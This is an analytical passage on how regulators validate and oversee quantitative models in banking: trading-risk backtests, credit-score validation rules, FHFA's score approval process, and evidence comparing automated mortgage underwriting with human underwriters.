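Regulators in the EU, Britain and the United States have all moved towards using the attribution test for monitoring, at least for a few years. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), which the European Commission adopted on 4 June, a desk that failed the test could keep its model until the end of 2029. For legal purposes, the bank would treat the two calculations as close even when the test showed they were not.

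The Commission observed that several desks had struggled to pass even where the failures "may not necessarily be linked to model deficiencies". It also wanted to avoid putting EU banks at a disadvantage to foreign rivals that did not face a binding test. In August the EU's banking authority, the EBA (2026), described the measure as under scrutiny by the European Parliament and the Council, which could still object. The measure applies from 1 January 2027 if neither objects, according to the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments*.

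In Britain, the PRA has delayed its new rules for internal models to 1 January 2028, and banks keep their existing permissions until then, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Implementation of Basel 3.1* (2026) explains. In June the PRA proposed extending the monitoring-only period for the attribution test from one year to three, according to MLex's *UK prudential watchdog sets out plans for market risk internal model approach* (2026).

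The American agencies published their proposal on 19 March 2026. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), a law firm's memorandum, explains that failing the attribution test would have no automatic consequences for the first three years, even in the red zone. A desk that failed the backtest would still lose the use of its model as soon as the agencies finished their quarterly review of the data. In *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, Gayed (2026) expected the Federal Reserve Board to vote on final capital rules on 10 December.

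The American proposal would keep the backtest binding while suspending the consequences of the attribution test. That is sensible because the backtest, unlike the attribution test, compares a model with actual trading results and has error rates that regulators can calculate, at least approximately.

### Removing a model and approving one

Under the rules, test results alone can lead to a penalty for a model or end a trading desk's use of it, but they cannot secure its approval. A bank that wants approval must give its supervisor a one-year report on both tests, and the supervisor can refuse even if the results are good. The American proposal restricts internal models to desks with prior supervisory approval, and the PRA likewise planned to grant permission desk by desk.

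The closest thing to automatic approval is the return of a model that people approved earlier. A desk that failed the attribution test must use the standardised calculation until it reaches the green zone and has stayed within the backtesting limits for 12 months. The Committee does not list a fresh approval among the conditions for returning. Even if good results alone were enough to bring the model back, they would only restore a permission that a supervisor had once given.

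Removal is also not fully mechanical. A bank can ask to disregard an exception if a risk factor with too little price data caused the loss and the bank already holds enough separate capital against that factor. The exception still counts if the supervisor objects. If a crisis causes many accurate models to fail at several banks, supervisors may let trading desks keep their models while the banks update them.

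There are good reasons to automate the removal of models but not their approval. Thirteen exceptions in a year are strong evidence that a model does not fit current markets, whatever the cause, but a year without exceptions is weak evidence that a model is right, because markets may have been calm. Wrongly removing a model is also likely to do less harm than wrongly approving one. A bank that loses a good model uses the standardised calculation and probably holds more capital than it needs, but a bank with a bad model might have too little capital in a crisis.

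### Why regulators accepted a mechanical test

The backtest has some practical features that many other checks lack. Its formula is public, so the bank and its supervisor can count the same exceptions and get the same answer. It produces a new outcome every trading day, whereas the Federal Reserve's economists had to follow borrowers for 18 months to learn which ones were bad. If exceptions are independent, regulators can calculate the error rates beforehand. The consequence is also fixed, so a bank knows before its sixth exception what will follow.

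The Committee valued the count because it was simple and required few assumptions. It argued that a clear framework, "though limited and imperfect", was better than pure judgement or a standard with no incentives. It did not argue that the test identified bad models better than experienced examiners could. The banks' request to use their own models had created the need for a check, and many banks already used backtests.

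### Low power, rare crises and gaming

The Committee admitted from the start that its backtest often missed real faults, a weakness statisticians call low power. It said supervisors could ask for more evidence, such as separate backtests for different parts of the bank's trading or tests at other confidence levels. Repeating the test each year also helps. If a model with 98% coverage never changed and its yearly results were independent, it would have only a 1.6% chance of finishing in the green zone five years in a row. But an accurate model would have a 43% chance of leaving the zone at least once in that time.

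A longer test would reduce both errors. With 1,000 days of data and the Committee's rule for drawing the boundary, the yellow zone would start at 15 exceptions. About 8% of accurate models would reach it, and about 10% of models with 98% coverage would stay below it. But collecting that much data would take four years, by which time the bank would probably have changed its positions and its model.

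Crises are a harder problem because data from ordinary periods, however plentiful, doesn't test how a model behaves in one. The traffic-light test had been in use for about a decade when the 2008 crisis began. According to the European Commission, the crisis exposed weaknesses in the rules that had left banks with too little capital for trading losses. The test also covers only 12 months, so exceptions from a crisis stop counting a year later. Because it counts exceptions without measuring their size, a loss slightly above value at risk has the same effect as one ten times larger.

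The Committee replied that no model built on past prices is immune to a sudden change in markets, and that supervisors could take the size of the losses into account. The later move to expected shortfall makes the capital requirement depend on how bad the worst days are, but the backtest still counts breaches of value at risk, so it mainly tests how often a model is wrong.

Banks may also try to game the measure. Suppose a bank reports a value at risk of $88 million when the accurate figure is $100 million. With normally distributed results, this gives 98% coverage. The bank will have more exceptions, so its multiplier under the 1996 scale will average about 3.32, compared with 3.05 for an accurate model. Yet its average capital requirement will be lower, at about $293 million compared with $305 million for an honest bank. On these assumptions, the fixed penalty is too small to remove the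 gain from cheating. The deterrent is the prospect that a supervisor will ask about the bank's exceptions, reject its explanations and perhaps disallow the model.

The current rules block some other ways of keeping the exception count artificially low. Banks must exclude fees and commissions from the profits they test, since steady fee income could hide trading losses. If the profit figure or the value at risk is missing for a day, that day counts as an exception. Banks must also count exceptions against both actual results and the results they would have had with unchanged positions, and use the higher total. But these rules cannot stop a bank from switching to a new model that produces lower risk estimates, as JPMorgan did in 2012 before heavy losses.

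## What statistical proof regulators require of credit scores

A trading desk can lose the use of its model if the model fails a backtest. A lender whose credit score fails the statistical test in American lending law loses only the right to give applicants points for their age. Whether or not the score passes, the law does not require a loan officer to look at the application. Regulators demand the most evidence in the mortgage market, where two new scores went through years of testing and a federal agency made the final decision.

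### Regulation B's four conditions

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and in 1976 Congress added race, age and other characteristics. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now administers, sets out how lenders must comply and distinguishes an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" credit scoring system from a "judgmental system", meaning any other way of evaluating applicants.

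The CFPB defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates applicants "mechanically", either alone or together with other information. It must meet four conditions to count as statistically sound:

1. Its data come from a comparison of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants who applied within a reasonable preceding period.
2. Its purpose is to evaluate applicants with respect to the lender's legitimate business interests, such as reducing bad debts.
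3. Its developers built and validated it by accepted statistical methods.
4. The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it to keep its predictive power.

These conditions set no minimum sample, pass mark or fixed interval between validations. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, its official commentary on the definitions, tells lenders to revalidate often enough to meet professional statistical standards. It suggests calculating the share of late payers in each score band, or checking whether recent applicants still resemble those in the validation sample.

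A lender may buy a score from another company but must validate it on its own borrowers once it has enough of them. If the score fails validation, it stops counting as statistically sound for that lender, even if it still works elsewhere. The lender can keep using it, but only under the rules for judgmental systems.

The practical difference is in how lenders may use age. The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* lets a statistically sound system score age directly, provided that applicants aged 62 or over score at least as well on age as the most favoured younger group. If a card gives 10 points to people in their twenties and 25 to people in their forties, a 70-year-old must get at least 25, regardless of the default data. In a judgmental system, a lender may consider age only to assess something else about the applicant, such as whether their income will last until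 the loan ends.

Regulation B is weak evidence that regulators let formulas replace loan officers in return for statistical proof, because a lender that ignores age can let a formula decide every application without meeting the four conditions.

### A validation worked by hand

Suppose a lender gives loans to 1,400 applicants regardless of their scores and later counts who paid. The last column shows a hypothetical worse year, with the same number of good payers but twice as many bad ones in every score band.

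| Score | Good payers | Bad payers | Default rate | Default rate in a worse year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 550 | 160 | 40 | 20% | 33.3% |
| 550 to 599 | 270 | 30 | 10% | 18.2% |
| 600 to 649 | 380 | 20 | 5% | 9.5% |
| 650 or more | 490 | 10 | 2% | 3.9% |

The default rate falls as the score rises, so the score puts the bands in the right order. A common measure of how well it ranks individuals is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen good payer has a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one. The AUC is 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect ranking.

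With 1,300 good payers and 100 bad ones, there are 130,000 possible pairs. Each of the 40 bad payers in the lowest band scores below 1,140 good payers and ties with 160. Counting a tie as half, that makes 1,220 correct rankings for each of them. The same calculation for the other bands gives

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{40(1140+80)+30(870+135)+20(490+190)+10(0+245)}{130{,}000} = \frac{95{,}000}{130{,}000} \approx 73\%$$

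In the worse year, the number of correctly ranked pairs and the total number of pairs both double, so the AUC is still 73%. But if a good loan earns $1,000 and a bad one loses $10,000, loans to borrowers scoring 600 to 649 earn $180,000 in the better year and lose $20,000 in the worse one. The lender should raise its cut-off from 600 to 650, but it couldn't tell that from the AUC.

The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin for national banks, also showed that a model can rank borrowers correctly while underestimating defaults. In its example, the odds of repayment at one score fell from 60 to 1 to 30 to 1. If the odds halved at every score, the ranking would not change, and the OCC noted that developers often called such a model valid. A bank therefore needs to check the default rates as well as the ranking.

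### What the OCC asked for in 1997

The OCC issued its bulletin after examiners found that some banks had staff who could not monitor a score's performance, and that others applied scores to products or regions the scores were not developed for. The OCC told managers to understand their scores thoroughly, validate them regularly and act when performance deteriorated. Large banks were to report on their scores at least quarterly. A bank that used a score in a new market was to test it there beforehand or soon afterwards, for example within three months. The OCC also warned that small-business scores developed in prosperous years needed retesting in a downturn.

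A bank could base its decisions on a score alone, though the OCC considered regular validation "particularly critical" in that case. The OCC worried more about people overriding the score. In the example above, if officers approved 25 of the 500 applicants who scored below 600, the bank would record a "low-side" override rate of 5%. The OCC expected the bank to track how those loans performed and phase out any kind of override that had not proved effective.

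Overrides also raised a legal concern. The OCC reasoned that if the score alone decided, two applicants with different scores were not in the same position, so treating them differently was not the type of discrimination called disparate treatment. An officer who made exceptions for some applicants and not others could introduce disparate treatment. In credit scoring, then, the supervisor asked banks to justify human intervention in individual cases, while still holding managers responsible for the model.

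In April 2026, the OCC replaced the bulletin with general guidance on models. National banks lost the bulletin's reporting cycle for scores, its definitions of override rates and its explanation of how fair-lending law applies to scoring. Regulation B's conditions are still law, but they bind only lenders that want to use age in their scores, so a bank that leaves age out can now largely decide for itself how much statistical proof it needs.

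### How a score gets into the mortgage market

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders, so they greatly influence which credit scores lenders use. They required scores from a single model, Classic FICO, for nearly 30 years, according to Fannie Mae (2026). In 2018, Congress told their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), to set up a process for validating alternatives. FHFA did so in a 2019 rule, *Validation and Approval of Credit Score Models*, which sets out four phases followed by FHFA's decision.

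| Step | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Solicitation | With FHFA's approval, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac invite applications | At least 90 days' notice; 120 days to apply in the first round |
| Application | The developer pays a fee, certifies that the score meets fair-lending rules and shows that lenders already use it | An answer on missing information within 60 days |
| Credit Score Assessment | Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or an independent tester runs the statistical tests | 180 days, plus up to 60 |
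| Business Assessment | The two companies study costs, fair lending, competition and their own operations | 240 days |
| Decision | FHFA approves or rejects each company's proposed decision | 45 days, which FHFA can extend |

The statistical tests cover accuracy, reliability and integrity. A score is accurate if it ranks borrowers correctly by their risk of default. In the first round, a score had to reach a benchmark that the two companies set. In later rounds, it must beat whatever score they already require. The accuracy test, like the AUC, measures ranking, so a score could pass it even if default rates had doubled at every score level.

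To show reliability, the tester must demonstrate accuracy at two or more points in the economic cycle, and a new score must be at least as reliable as the existing one. This gives some protection against scores that work only in calm years, but two points are few, and neither has to be a severe recession. Integrity means the score uses relevant data covering a reasonable amount of the borrower's credit history and financial performance. The tester might check whether the developer has left out or discounted available information.

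The developer does not evaluate its own scoring model here. The companies that run or commission the tests lose money when borrowers default, so they have a reason to want accurate scores.

FHFA's *Credit Scores* (2026) gives the history. The companies published their solicitation in February 2020, and that November FHFA announced that Classic FICO had been validated for continued use. FHFA approved two newer scores, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, in October 2022, 32 months after the solicitation. It said both had exceeded the thresholds for accuracy, reliability and integrity, but its summary gives no figures. The companies later released past scores from both models for loans going back to 2013, so outsiders can run their own comparisons.

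Another three and a half years passed before either score came into use. FHFA had planned to start in late 2025 but postponed after the industry asked for changes. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac began accepting VantageScore 4.0 from a limited group of lenders in April 2026 and from all approved lenders on 9 September. As of early October, they still did not accept loans with FICO 10T scores.

Under the original plan, lenders would supply both new scores with every loan. For now, they choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0 for each loan. A lender could therefore calculate both and submit whichever makes the borrower look safer, and testing each score separately does not measure that risk. FHFA has promised measures to limit risk "as appropriate", and in September the companies aligned their fees for loans using either score.

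The rule gives FHFA the final decision but does not name an official who must answer for it. The agency can reject a score that passed every test, attach conditions to its approval, or require the companies to accept several scores at once. So even in the most demanding statistical process in American credit scoring, people still decide whether to approve a model.

### The European Union's rules

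The EU's AI Act classifies as high risk any AI system that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit scores, except systems that detect financial fraud. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must manage its risks, use suitable data, document how it works and declare how accurate it is. The Act sets no minimum accuracy. It also lets the provider of a credit-scoring system assess its own compliance before the system goes on sale, without a check by an outside body.

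The Act requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it and disregard its output. Lenders must assign that oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, though those people do not necessarily have to review every application. The EU requires less independent proof before a score comes into use than the American mortgage process does, but more human oversight afterwards.

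None of these duties applies to credit scores yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* says the amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems count as high risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

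### Applicants with no recorded outcome

The lender in the worked example could measure an AUC of 73% because it had lent to everyone. An ordinary lender with a cut-off of 600 would turn away the 500 applicants in the two lower bands and never learn whether they would have paid. It would have only 870 good payers and 30 bad ones to study. Among them, the AUC is 16,050 correct rankings out of 26,100 pairs, or 61%. The score is as good as before, but its AUC is lower because the easiest cases to tell apart are missing.

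A score can also make the opposite error. Suppose it gives low marks to recent immigrants because they have short credit records, although most of them would repay. The lender would refuse them, and its validation data would not show the mistake. Regulation B's first condition refers to creditworthy and uncreditworthy *applicants*, but a lender observes repayment only among those who became borrowers.

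Overrides supply a little evidence, since loan officers approve some people below the cut-off. But they choose people who look better than their scores, so the results may not apply to other refused applicants. A random sample would be more informative. If the lender in the example accepted one in ten of the applicants it would normally refuse, chosen at random, it would make 50 extra loans and expect to lose $27,000 on them, or about 5% of its $570,000 profit on the others. It would also see only about seven defaults, too few to learn much about any particular group.

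FHFA's process has the same gap. Under the rule, the tests use mortgages that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac bought, and for decades Classic FICO scores helped determine which mortgages those were. This can favor a new score in the comparison, because Classic FICO looks less accurate among borrowers it helped select, as the score in the example did, while a score not used for selection would usually lose less apparent accuracy. The tests also cannot show how well the new scores rank people whom the old one kept out of the market. FHFA expects the new scores to assess risk more accurately partly because they consider rent payments, which could matter most for people with little other credit history.

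### Unequal effects between groups

A score can rank borrowers well overall and still make errors more often for one group. In the example, 430 of the 1,300 good payers score below 600. Suppose 300 of the good payers belong to a minority group and 150 of those are among the 430. The lender then refuses half of the minority's good payers but 28% of everyone else's (280 of 1,000). Spreading the refusals evenly across the two groups would not change the AUC for all borrowers.

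For nearly 50 years, Regulation B allowed people to challenge this kind of result under its "effects test", better known as disparate impact. A neutral rule that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be illegal even if the lender intended no harm, unless the rule served a legitimate business need that a less harmful one could not meet. But good statistics were already a strong defence. In 1997 the OCC said it would accept a variable without further scrutiny if it was statistically related to loan performance and had "an understandable relationship" to the applicant's creditworthiness. A machine-learning model that predicts well for reasons nobody can explain might not meet the second requirement.

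The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April, removed the effects test after a consultation that drew about 64,500 comments. The CFPB argued that the Act's text does not mention effects and that earlier regulators had relied on congressional reports instead. Since July, the regulation has no longer treated an unequal effect as a violation in itself. It still bans deliberate discrimination, including the use of neutral-looking criteria as intentional stand-ins for race or sex.

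The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and three other organisations are challenging the rule in a federal court in Washington. On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second case. Rouzer (2026) reported the filing in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, written for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the two groups.

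Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under a separate law, the Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015. FHFA's rule still requires Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to compare a new score's effects on different groups with those of the current one, and to consider its effect on access to credit. The rule sets no pass mark for that comparison, so the two companies and FHFA have to judge whether a more accurate score justifies a change in who can get a mortgage.

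## What comparisons with human reviewers showed in mortgage underwriting and valuation

The credit scores that FHFA approves cover only how a borrower has handled debt. Before deciding on a mortgage, a lender must also weigh the borrower's income, savings and other commitments, and judge what the house is worth. Since 1995, software has done much of this work for American lenders. In 1998 a federal agency stopped requiring a qualified person to certify a review of the borrower's credit when approved software had accepted the application. This is probably the closest that American regulators have come to removing a human signature, although somebody at the lender still signs for the data. The best-known comparison with human underwriters favoured the software, but it came from the software's owner and appeared four years after the rule changed.

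### What an underwriter certifies

An underwriter judges whether a borrower is likely to repay a mortgage, and whether the house would cover the loan if they didn't. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), part of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), insures lenders against default. Under eCFR's *Direct Endorsement process*, the lender determines that a loan qualifies for this insurance, and HUD generally does not review the application before the lender makes the loan. HUD had therefore left the decision to lenders' own underwriters, and relied on their certificates, before it accepted any software.

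Until 1998, an underwriter had to certify for every loan that they had personally reviewed the appraisal and the credit application. That March, HUD (1998) issued a new form with two alternative certifications. If the software referred the loan to a person, the underwriter certified that they had reviewed the whole file and "used due diligence". If the software accepted the loan, a representative of the lender certified that the data were sound, that an underwriter had reviewed any appraisal, and that the loan was eligible for insurance.

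On another page of the same form, an officer of the lender still certified that the loan met legal income and credit requirements "in the judgment of the undersigned". So people still signed for accepted loans, but none of the signers had to be an underwriter who had examined the borrower's credit.

### Loan Prospector and Desktop Underwriter

Freddie Mac introduced Loan Prospector, an automated underwriting system, in 1995, and Fannie Mae followed with Desktop Underwriter. Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006) describes Loan Prospector as the first statistically based one for home mortgages. By 2002, about two-thirds of American home mortgages went through one of these two systems or a lender's own.

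Under the older manual rules, one serious weakness often ruled an applicant out. Loan Prospector estimated risk from the record of past mortgages, so a strength in one area could make up for a weakness in another. By 2003, for example, a borrower with strong credit could borrow the full price of a house if debt payments took no more than 41% of their income and they had two months' payments in reserve. An "accept" meant the lender could sell the loan to Freddie Mac straight away, and a "caution" sent it back for closer review. The lender could still refuse a loan the software accepted, or make one the software did not accept.

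*Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003) traces the system's origins to a rush of refinancing in 1992 and 1993, when loans took an average of two months to close. Research on racial discrimination in lending had also led to calls for more objective decisions. Many people doubted that the software would work, and Senator Carol Moseley Braun asked both companies for written assurances that it would be good for borrowers.

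Freddie Mac replied in 1996 that statistical models would be more accurate, less subjective and cheaper than human underwriters. Gates and colleagues, who worked for Freddie Mac, later described this reply as "a set of promises". The company was similarly confident in its marketing, claiming "consistency and accuracy no human underwriter can match" in American Banker's *Underwriting Software Turning Small Lenders Into Bigger Competitors*. By then, more than 1,000 mortgage firms were already using Desktop Underwriter.

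### Human and machine ratings of the same loans

In 2002, Gates, Perry and Zorn published a direct comparison of human underwriters and Loan Prospector. They used nearly 1,000 loans that a major lender had made in 1993 and 1994 and Freddie Mac had bought in 1995 under an affordable-housing initiative. Human underwriters had rated each loan. The researchers ran the same loans through reconstructions of the 1995 and 2000 versions of Loan Prospector, then checked which borrowers had fallen 90 days behind by mid-2001.

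In the table below, a delinquency figure of 1 is the average for the whole sample, so loans at 0.21 went seriously overdue about a fifth as often as the average loan.

| Ratings | Share of loans, 1995 version | Delinquency, 1995 version | Share of loans, 2000 version | Delinquency, 2000 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 24.0% | 0.21 | 44.7% | 0.66 |
| Software accepts, people doubt | 20.8% | 0.21 | 42.7% | 0.75 |
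| Software doubts, people accept | 27.5% | 1.75 | 6.9% | 3.52 |
| Both doubt | 27.7% | 1.52 | 5.8% | 2.55 |

Where the 1995 version and the underwriters disagreed, the software was usually right. Loans that only the software accepted did as well as loans that both accepted, while loans that only the people accepted did slightly worse than those that both doubted. Combining the rows makes the underwriters look worse still:

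$$\frac{24.0 \times 0.21 + 27.5 \times 1.75}{51.5} \approx 1.03 \qquad \frac{20.8 \times 0.21 + 27.7 \times 1.52}{48.5} \approx 0.96$$

The first figure is the delinquency of all the loans the underwriters accepted, and the second is the delinquency of all the loans they doubted. In this sample, the underwriters' ratings gave practically no information about which borrowers would fall behind.

The published statistics imply that about 10% of the loans went 90 days overdue. This is enough to estimate error rates, if an accepted loan that went overdue counts as a miss and a doubted loan that did not go overdue counts as a false alarm.

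| Reviewer | Loans accepted | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human underwriters | 52% | 53% | 49% |
| Loan Prospector, 1995 version | 45% | 9% | 51% |
| Loan Prospector, 2000 version | 87% | 61% | 10% |

The 1995 version was far better than the underwriters, because it accepted many fewer bad loans and about the same share of good ones. The 2000 version is harder to compare with them, because it accepted more of the bad loans than they did but also nearly all of the good ones. The loans it accepted went overdue more than three times as often as those the 1995 version accepted. Gates and colleagues attribute rising approval rates to better prediction, but Freddie Mac must also have chosen a cut-off that let in more risk.

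### Minority and low-income borrowers

The 2002 study found that Loan Prospector predicted default better than manual underwriting for both minority and non-minority families, and that each new version accepted more applicants, especially minority applicants. Gates and colleagues found a similar pattern by income. For the same set of 2002 applications, the 1995 version would have accepted about 52% of low- and moderate-income households, while the 2002 version accepted 83% of them and 90% of better-off households.

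A system can therefore approve more minority applicants than human underwriters would and still approve them less often than white applicants. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) found such a gap in approvals by the government-backed systems, which do not use race. Minority applicants tended to have lower credit scores and more debt, and observable risk factors explained most of the racial difference in lenders' refusals. These findings are consistent with the software ranking risk accurately, but its inputs could still be unfair, since past discrimination may have affected people's credit records and savings.

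### How far to trust the comparison

Freddie Mac owned the software, bought the loans and employed the researchers, and it had a lot at stake. According to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Study*, the research could affect new class-action lawsuits against both companies, and HUD was investigating whether their systems had hurt minority homebuyers.

The sample has problems that an independent researcher would also have faced. It came from one lender's affordable-housing loans, so the underwriters may have applied unusually flexible standards. Like the data in FHFA's tests of credit scores, it leaves out anyone the lender turned away. The 2000 version also had an unfair advantage, because Freddie Mac built it after these borrowers had been paying for several years and may have used their records. The 1995 version had much less of this advantage, so its results are stronger evidence.

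Borrowers also repaid these loans mostly in good times, and an accurate ranking from such a period does not show how many would default if house prices fell nationwide.

### What FHA asked for before it accepted the software

FHA did not wait for a comparison with human underwriters. It set out its own conditions in HUD's *Mortgagee Letter 96-34* (1996), a notice to lenders:

1. The developer explained how the system worked and showed that many FHA lenders already used it.
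2. The system could approve a loan or refer it to a person, but never reject it.
3. The developer showed, on an adequate sample of FHA loans, that the system predicted default for different groups of borrowers.
4. FHA controlled the cut-off between "accept" and "refer".
5. A few lenders tried the system on a limited number of loans, unless FHA waived the trial.
6. FHA went on evaluating the system after approval and could revoke the approval at any time.

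During the trial, FHA might also examine whether a referral made underwriters less willing to approve loans they would previously have accepted. This was a sensible precaution, since an underwriter who knows the software referred a loan is not giving a fully independent opinion. But FHA set no minimum accuracy and did not require the software to outperform people.

FHA approved Loan Prospector for use from 2 March 1998. HUD's *Mortgagee Letter 98-14* (1998) called it an effective predictor of default on FHA loans but gave no figures. HUD assigned Loan Prospector an underwriter's identification number, which went on the worksheet in place of a person's. The regulation still required a personal review, so HUD waived that requirement until a new rule came into force.

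HUD issued that rule, *Single Family Mortgage Insurance; Electronic Underwriting* (1998), in May without consulting the public first. It argued that a delay would deprive lenders of the software's efficiencies and that the change would harm nobody, because a person would review every application the software did not accept. In public, HUD also promoted the software mainly for its speed. HUD Secretary Andrew Cuomo told the press that FHA could now evaluate an application in two minutes, "more than 20,000 times faster than before", as the Los Angeles Times' *FHA to Use Computerized Loan System* reported.

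When HUD did invite comments, it received one, from an underwriter. The underwriter thought it would be prudent to keep a qualified person signing off on each loan, partly because someone had to check the information and judge whether a house needed repairs. HUD made no changes and replied in the final rule, *Single Family Mortgage Insurance; Electronic Underwriting* (2000), that the lender would still sign for the data and an underwriter would still review the property.

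By then HUD had also approved Desktop Underwriter. American Banker reported that lenders had tried the system on more than 4,000 FHA loans and that it had approved almost 55% of them. An approval rate shows how much work the software could save, but not whether the borrowers would repay, which takes years to find out. FHA required evidence before it delegated the credit review, but the evidence it is known to have required concerned prediction, and its stated reasons for acting quickly were cost and speed.

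### How the TOTAL scorecard works

FHA had approved private scoring formulas that only their developers knew. It spent four years building its own, TOTAL, and withdrew its approval of the private ones. HUD's *FHA TOTAL Mortgage Scorecard* (2003), the rule that introduced it, claimed that TOTAL predicted delinquency on FHA loans better than any other available underwriting method. Once again, HUD published the rule before consulting the public and gave no figures in it.

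TOTAL is a formula that runs inside other underwriting systems, including those of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Nearly all FHA loans must now go through it, apart from some simple refinancings and transfers of existing loans. HUD's *TOTAL Scorecard* gives the two possible results:

- **Accept.** FHA will insure the loan without a manual review of the borrower's credit, unless one of the downgrade rules applies. The lender also needs fewer documents.
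- **Refer.** One of the lender's FHA-registered underwriters must review the application in full. The lender may not use TOTAL's result as the basis for a rejection, a ban that remains in the current regulation in the eCFR.

A loan may break another FHA rule even if the borrower is accepted. FHA's handbook chapter *Underwriting with an Automated Underwriting System* (2015) requires the lender to correct the problem and run the loan again, or to resolve it another way and explain in writing how.

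Lenders must downgrade an "accept" to a manual review in some cases. HUD's *Mortgagee Letter 2013-25* (2013) requires a person to underwrite the loan if the borrower disputes $1,000 or more of overdue or otherwise negative accounts, not counting medical debt. HUD explained in a companion letter that the credit score TOTAL uses leaves out disputed accounts. A borrower who disputes a $1,200 unpaid card bill may therefore get an "accept" that doesn't account for the bill. The handbook also requires a downgrade after a recent bankruptcy or foreclosure, and when the file contains important information that TOTAL cannot evaluate.

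These rules send a case to a person when it involves a problem that FHA already knows the software can't detect. They work only if someone at the lender notices the problem, and they don't cover problems that FHA doesn't know the software misses.

The lender is responsible for the data and, under the 2003 rule, "solely responsible for the underwriting decision". HUD still tells lenders not to accept or deny a loan based solely on TOTAL. But FHA will insure an accepted loan even if no underwriter has examined the borrower's credit, so the lender can be responsible for a judgement that none of its staff made. HUD also warned lenders that not every "accept" is valid, because the result is only as reliable as the information they enter.

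The certificate about the data matters because a lender can submit the same application more than once. In 2003 a lender could pay Freddie Mac about $20 and submit an application to Loan Prospector up to 15 times. This helped lenders correct mistakes and find a loan that suited the borrower, but it also let a dishonest lender change the borrower's stated income until the software accepted the application.

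### Automated approvals and the mortgage crisis

In July 2006, shortly before the American mortgage crisis, Freddie Mac was changing Loan Prospector to approve thousands of borderline borrowers. The company wanted to meet its affordable-housing goals, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Housing Goals Prompt Freddie Underwriting Changes* (2006), which noted that it might be taking on more risk. Two years later, as mortgage losses grew, the government took control of both Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae.

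This shows how little a favourable comparison protects against later decisions. The 1990s evidence concerned particular versions of Loan Prospector at particular cut-offs, and Freddie Mac could change both. It doesn't show that software approved worse loans than people would have. Lenders made bad loans by both methods, and many accepted incomes that borrowers stated without proof, which neither a person nor a program could assess properly.

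Comparisons of individual loans also cannot detect the software's effect on the housing market. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2024), in *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom*, studied places where lenders adopted Loan Prospector early. Adoption raised the share of loans that were large relative to the borrower's income by around 30%, and these places had an early housing boom. Rising prices make default less likely, since an owner in trouble can sell the house and repay the loan. Widely used underwriting software can therefore help create the conditions in which its own approvals look sound, and a test on 1,000 past loans treats those conditions as fixed.

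### Removing a compulsory human review

After the crisis, FHA partly reversed its policy. From April 2013, TOTAL had to refer every borrower with a credit score below 620 and debt payments above 43% of income to human review, however good the rest of the application was. FHA dropped this requirement in August 2016, so researchers could see what the compulsory review had achieved.

*Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets* (Gao, Yi and Zhang, 2024) compared borrowers with credit scores below 620 with higher-scoring borrowers, whom the change did not affect. Before the change, 8% to 9% of loans to the low-score group went to people above the 43% debt-to-income limit. Five months after it, the share was nearly 37%, with no similar jump among higher-scoring borrowers. Total lending to the low-score group rose by about 10%.

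After the change, delinquency in the low-score group did not rise detectably relative to the others, even in areas where unemployment rose most. About 6% of borrowers in the sample fell 90 days behind within two years. The compulsory review had apparently kept out many people who would have repaid. This is better evidence than Freddie Mac's comparison because the researchers did not own the software and observed an actual change in the rules. However, the main results cover only the first two years of loans made from 2015 to 2017, when the American economy was growing.

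The software may also have increased lending partly by protecting lenders from blame, and not necessarily by assessing loans better. Banks, which probably worry more about regulators than other mortgage firms do, increased their FHA lending to this group by 16%, compared with about 11% for the other firms. Gao and colleagues suggest that lenders feared FHA would question risky loans that their own underwriters had approved, and that an "accept" from FHA's formula eased this fear.

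The benefits were uneven. Lending rose by 10% for white borrowers and 1% for Black borrowers, and by 12% for higher-income borrowers and 3% for lower-income borrowers. In the researchers' model, lenders' approvals account for between a third and a half of these gaps, and differences in how much people wanted to borrow account for the rest. In March 2019, FHA resumed sending some of these applications to human underwriters.

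### Valuing a house without an appraiser

When FHA dropped the personal review of credit, it kept the personal review of the appraisal. This was partly because a credit record is already data, while somebody usually has to visit a house to find a leaking roof.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have gone further by waiving appraisals on some of the loans they buy. They compare the price or the lender's own estimate with the output of an automated valuation model, which estimates a house's price from property records and recent sales nearby. If the figure looks reasonable and the loan meets certain other conditions, the company may offer a waiver. Freddie Mac estimated that its waivers had saved families more than $2 billion in appraisal costs since 2017, but that figure doesn't show how accurate the valuations were.

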